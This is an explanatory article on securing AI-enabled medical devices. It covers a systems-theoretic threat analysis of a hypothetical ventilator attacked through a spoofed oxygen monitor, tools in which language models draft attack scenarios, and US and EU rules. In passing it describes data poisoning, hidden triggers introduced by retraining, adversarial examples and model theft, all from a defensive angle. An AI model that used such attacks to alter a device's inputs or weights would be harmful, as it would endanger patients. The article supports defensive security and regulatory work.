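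The manufacturer then has to pass the relevant security risks on to its safety assessment, and it can leave some out. Jung and Son (2026), in *Regulatory Approaches to Cybersecurity Risk Management for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*, compared ten Korean, American and European documents. They warn that a process built around patient injury may give low priority to threats that mainly affect information or system integrity. The theft of a network's weights, for example, injures nobody immediately, but the thief can use them to prepare adversarial examples like those that misled the heart-trace network.

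### A systems-theoretic analysis of a ventilator

Manufacturers can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec) to find the threats that their argument that the risk is controlled has to cover. The analyst draws the device and its surroundings as control loops, showing who or what gives each command, what the command acts on and what information comes back. The analyst then works backwards from the harm to its possible causes.

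| Step | Result for the hypothetical ventilator |
|---|---|
| Loss | The patient suffers a lung injury |
| Hazard | The breath pressure is higher than the patient's lungs can bear |
| Control action | The neural network raises the pressure |
| Unsafe control action | The network raises the pressure although the patient has enough oxygen |
| Causal scenario | An attacker takes over the bedside monitor, which then reports 82% blood oxygen when the true value is 96% |
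| Requirement | The ventilator never exceeds the last confirmed pressure by more than 4 cmH₂O, and sounds an alarm when it reaches that limit |
| Test | Engineers connect the ventilator to an artificial lung, send it false oxygen readings and measure the pressure |

Suppose the clinician confirmed a pressure of 20 cmH₂O, and the network adds 2 every ten minutes while the oxygen reading stays low. Without the limiter, the pressure would reach 34 after 70 minutes. The limiter stops it at 24 after 20 minutes, and the alarm calls someone to the bedside. An engineer who examined each part for failures could easily miss the danger, because the monitor's messages carry valid authentication codes, the network responds as its developers trained it to, and the valve delivers the commanded pressure.

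For each control action, the analyst considers four ways it could be unsafe: the controller gives it when it shouldn't, fails to give it when it should, gives it at the wrong time, or continues it for too long or not long enough. If the monitor falsely reports an oxygen saturation of 98% for a patient whose true saturation is 82%, the network fails to raise the pressure. The limiter does not prevent this, so the manufacturer needs another requirement, perhaps an oxygen sensor connected directly to the ventilator.

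To match the scenario, the engineers should send readings with valid codes. The ventilator would reject readings without them, and the test would then show that authentication works but not that the limiter does. The engineers should also restart the ventilator during the test. If it treated its current pressure of 24 cmH₂O as confirmed after a restart, an attacker who could cause restarts could raise the pressure by 4 cmH₂O with each restart.

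The requirement can also delay treatment. A patient whose oxygen really is 82% may need a pressure of 30, but will have to wait until a clinician answers the alarm and confirms it. Such conflicts are easier to deal with early in the design, which is when Becker wants the analysis to begin.

STPA-Sec doesn't estimate how likely an attack is, and it can't guarantee a complete list of scenarios. If the analyst leaves the technician's laptop off the diagram, no scenario will involve it.

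### SAM and SAMD

The diagram is hard to complete because patients and hospitals often choose the glucose meter, camera or phone after buying the software, so a manufacturer may have to consider every compatible model. Mitra and colleagues describe a method called SAM that helps with this. The analyst first adapts a template of a typical medical device with machine learning. Two questionnaires then cover which other equipment is compatible and which technologies each part uses. The analyst searches a public database for known flaws in those technologies, and a language model describes how an attacker might use a flaw to feed the neural network false data.

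The group applied SAM's template to an insulin-dosing app and to software that measures bone density from CT scans. They reported no accuracy figures for the method, so these cases show only that an analyst can use it.

*SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) automates more of the work. Its tool extracts the technologies from a device's documents and retrieves up to ten of the newest known flaws for each. Using separate prompts, a language model discards flaws that could not lead to false data and turns each remaining flaw into a five-stage attack scenario. The paper tests the tool on five authorised products, including the two from the SAM work.

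| Stage | Result | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding technologies in the documents | Found all 30 | The researchers |
| Selecting relevant flaws | Selected 57 of 165, of which 36 were relevant (63.2%) | The researchers |
| Writing attack scenarios | 32 of 36 judged correct | Two other language models |

The paper reports a scenario accuracy of 95.3%, averaged over the five products. Each product counts equally in that average, although one had a single scenario and another had 17, of which about three-quarters were correct. Across all scenarios, 89% were correct.

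The judges checked whether each scenario fitted the device's description and the known flaw. They could not check whether the attack would work, and nobody tried it. The researchers reviewed only five scenarios, while choosing which language model to use. As listed in the paper, one of those five pairs Linux with CVE-2019-0708, a flaw in Windows. Hallajiyan and colleagues recommend that a person review the final output, and this example suggests that the reviewer should know the technology well.

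Missing a flaw is worse than raising a false lead, which an analyst can discard in a few minutes. The researchers checked 22 of the 108 flaws that the tool had rejected and found none that were relevant. With a sample that small, the tool could still have wrongly rejected about a dozen relevant flaws. The limit of ten recent records per technology is probably a bigger weakness. Of the 36 relevant flaws, 35 dated from 2025, but an operating system can have thousands of known flaws, and an old phone or scanner may be affected by older ones that the limit excludes.

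The tool's results also depend on what the documents contain. It found every technology they mentioned, but manufacturers keep many details confidential, so it would work better inside the company that makes the device. Its clearest advantage is speed. The slowest analysis took just over three minutes, while the researchers estimate that a person would have needed about five and a half hours. A manufacturer could repeat the analysis every week while a product is in use.

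### What public summaries leave out

Outsiders can see little of the evidence that manufacturers give regulators. The FDA usually publishes a summary when it clears a device, and Mitra and colleagues searched these summaries for signs of a security risk assessment. For over 65% of the AI devices, they found either no information about the assessment method or a method they considered inadequate. No summary mentioned such an assessment until 2014, but more have done so since.

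This finding is weaker evidence of poor security than it sounds. A summary may omit work that the manufacturer did and the FDA reviewed, partly because a detailed account of a device's weaknesses would help attackers. The figure also groups summaries that describe no method with those whose method the researchers considered inadequate, based on their view that a good method must cover the whole connected system. Many of the devices also reached the market before US law specifically required cybersecurity information. Still, a hospital cannot tell from a summary without this information whether the manufacturer tested its device thoroughly or did nothing.

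### What US regulators require

The legal requirement comes from section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which took effect on 29 March 2023. It covers "cyber devices", meaning devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to cyber-threats. The FDA interprets the ability to connect broadly, so a USB port or Bluetooth is enough even if the manufacturer never intended an internet connection. An applicant must provide:

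- a plan to find and address vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale, including a procedure for disclosing them;
- processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, with patches on a regular cycle and faster ones for critical flaws;
- a software bill of materials, which is a list of all the software components in the device.

The software list would help with problems like the DCMTK flaws, because a hospital that received it could see whether an imaging product contained the toolkit.

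The FDA's February 2026 cybersecurity guidance describes how manufacturers can meet these requirements. According to NSF's *FDA Updates Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026), the revision added no new technical requirements and mainly aligned the text with new quality-management rules. The guidance is not binding, but Jung and Son observe that FDA reviewers in effect expect manufacturers to follow it.

The guidance, which covers software in general, recommends authenticating incoming data and, where appropriate, checking that values fall within safe limits. The FDA warns that cryptographic authentication does not show that data is valid. An attacker who takes over the bedside monitor exploits this weakness. The FDA also recommends verifying software and configuration before the device runs them. A manufacturer should name the neural network's weights in its documents so that nobody leaves them out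 of this check.

The FDA's separate draft guidance on AI devices, published in January 2025, covers attacks on neural networks in more detail. The threats it lists include data poisoning (tampering with training examples), model evasion (inputs designed to mislead the network) and model stealing. The draft is not yet final. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency made finishing it a top priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

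The FDA's thinking on generative AI is at an earlier stage. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a proposal to evaluate such devices somewhat as hospitals evaluate clinicians, first with tests of knowledge and safe behaviour and then with evidence from realistic use. The proposal takes this approach because nobody can test every input to these devices. But a device that performs well on typical cases can still fail on one that an attacker has designed, so the evaluation would also need to include attack tests.

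### Standards

Manufacturers and reviewers can use standards as a shared way to organise the evidence. IEC 81001-5-1 sets out security activities across the life of health software, from design to maintenance, and the FDA lists it as one possible framework for secure development. IEC TR 60601-4-5 covers the security capabilities of the device itself, and Korea's regulator drew on it for a checklist that includes user authentication and system integrity. For the ventilator, IEC 81001-5-1 would help show that the manufacturer has a process for handling newly reported flaws, and IEC TR 60601-4-5 would help show that the ventilator can authenticate whoever changes its settings. The manufacturer would still need to do the test with the artificial lung.

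The FDA refers to two documents on security risk management from AAMI, an American association that develops device standards. TIR57 explains how the security and safety assessments should connect, and SW96 sets specific requirements. The FDA recognised another AAMI report, CR515, in March 2026. Recognition lets a manufacturer cite a document in its application but does not oblige anyone to follow it.

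### What EU regulators require

The EU's Medical Device Regulation addresses cybersecurity in Annex I, which lists general safety and performance requirements, rather than in a separate chapter. The annex covers information security in software development and requires manufacturers to specify minimum IT security measures. Guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents the member states, explains how to apply these provisions.

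Jung and Son report that the EU guidance treats cybersecurity risk as a subset of ordinary device risk, which the regulation defines by the probability and severity of harm. A manufacturer that sells in both the EU and the US therefore has to give a probability in the EU that the FDA considers impossible to quantify from past data or modelling. It could use an exploitability rating instead and explain why. This is reasonable as long as nobody reads a "low" rating as a measured frequency.

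Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, their protections must address tampering with training data or pre-trained components, and inputs designed to make the model err. An AI medical device generally counts as high-risk if a notified body has to assess it. Makers of most devices in the lowest risk class declare conformity themselves, so those devices are usually not high-risk under the Act.

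Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties begin for medical devices on 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Under either timetable, Article 15 does not yet bind device manufacturers in December 2026, but a device now in development may well go on sale after it does.

| Rule | False inputs | Altered models | Peripheral devices |
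|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B | General duty of security | General duty of security | Covers "related systems" |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | Authenticate data and check its range | Verify software and configuration | Analyse the whole connected system |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | General duty to control risk | General duty to control risk | Combinations of devices must be safe |
| Article 15 of the AI Act | Names inputs designed to mislead a model | Names tampering with training data and pre-trained components | No separate provision |

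None of these rules sets a numerical limit on an attacker's influence, so the ventilator's manufacturer has to choose the 4 cmH₂O limit and justify it medically.

### Updates and older devices

After retraining a network, engineers have to redo its accuracy tests, attack tests and robustness certificates, because all of them depend on the weights. The ventilator's limiter test remains valid if the limiter and the path from it to the valve have not changed, because the test result does not depend on the network's output. A company that expects to retrain often therefore has a practical reason to base its safety argument on a separate limiter.

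The FDA asks for less cybersecurity documentation when a change is unlikely to affect security. Its examples include a change to an algorithm that leaves the software's structure and connections alone. Less documentation makes sense for a corrected formula, but retraining can fit the same description, and it can make a network more sensitive to adversarial examples or introduce a hidden trigger from poisoned data. A manufacturer should therefore repeat its attack tests after retraining, even where the FDA asks for less documentation. It could commit to this in advance in the change plan that the FDA allows for AI devices.

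An update protects only the devices that receive it. If 6,000 of 10,000 ventilators run the newest version, evidence about that version does not apply to the other 4,000. The agency recommends assessing each new flaw separately for every version still in use. It also wants manufacturers to record what share of known flaws they have patched, how long each patch took, and how long it then took to reach the devices.

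Section 524B applies to new submissions, so a device authorised before March 2023 can stay in use without meeting it. If the manufacturer later needs authorisation to modify the device, the section applies to that submission. A new product may therefore have to meet a higher standard than an old one that does the same job. The FDA gives the example of alarm software for a nurses' station that lacks the encryption to resist a recently discovered threat. The agency would probably refuse to clear it unless the manufacturer supplied adequate evidence, because nurses depend on accurate alarms.

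When a manufacturer cannot redesign an older device, the FDA suggests compensating controls, which are protections outside the device, such as a firewall that lets a ventilator communicate only with its monitor. A hospital can manage such a firewall, but a patient with an old insulin pump probably can't. The agency therefore says that a manufacturer should transfer a risk to users only if they can manage it, and should explain in advance what will happen when support ends.

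Regulators may also hear little about attacks on devices already in use. Jung and Son found that neither the United States nor the EU requires manufacturers to report a cyber-incident through the device-safety system unless it meets the ordinary reporting criteria, which centre on harm to patients. If an attacker altered a ventilator's oxygen readings for a week and no patient came to harm, the regulator might never learn that the attack had worked. South Korea does require manufacturers to report electronic intrusions that affect a digital medical device.
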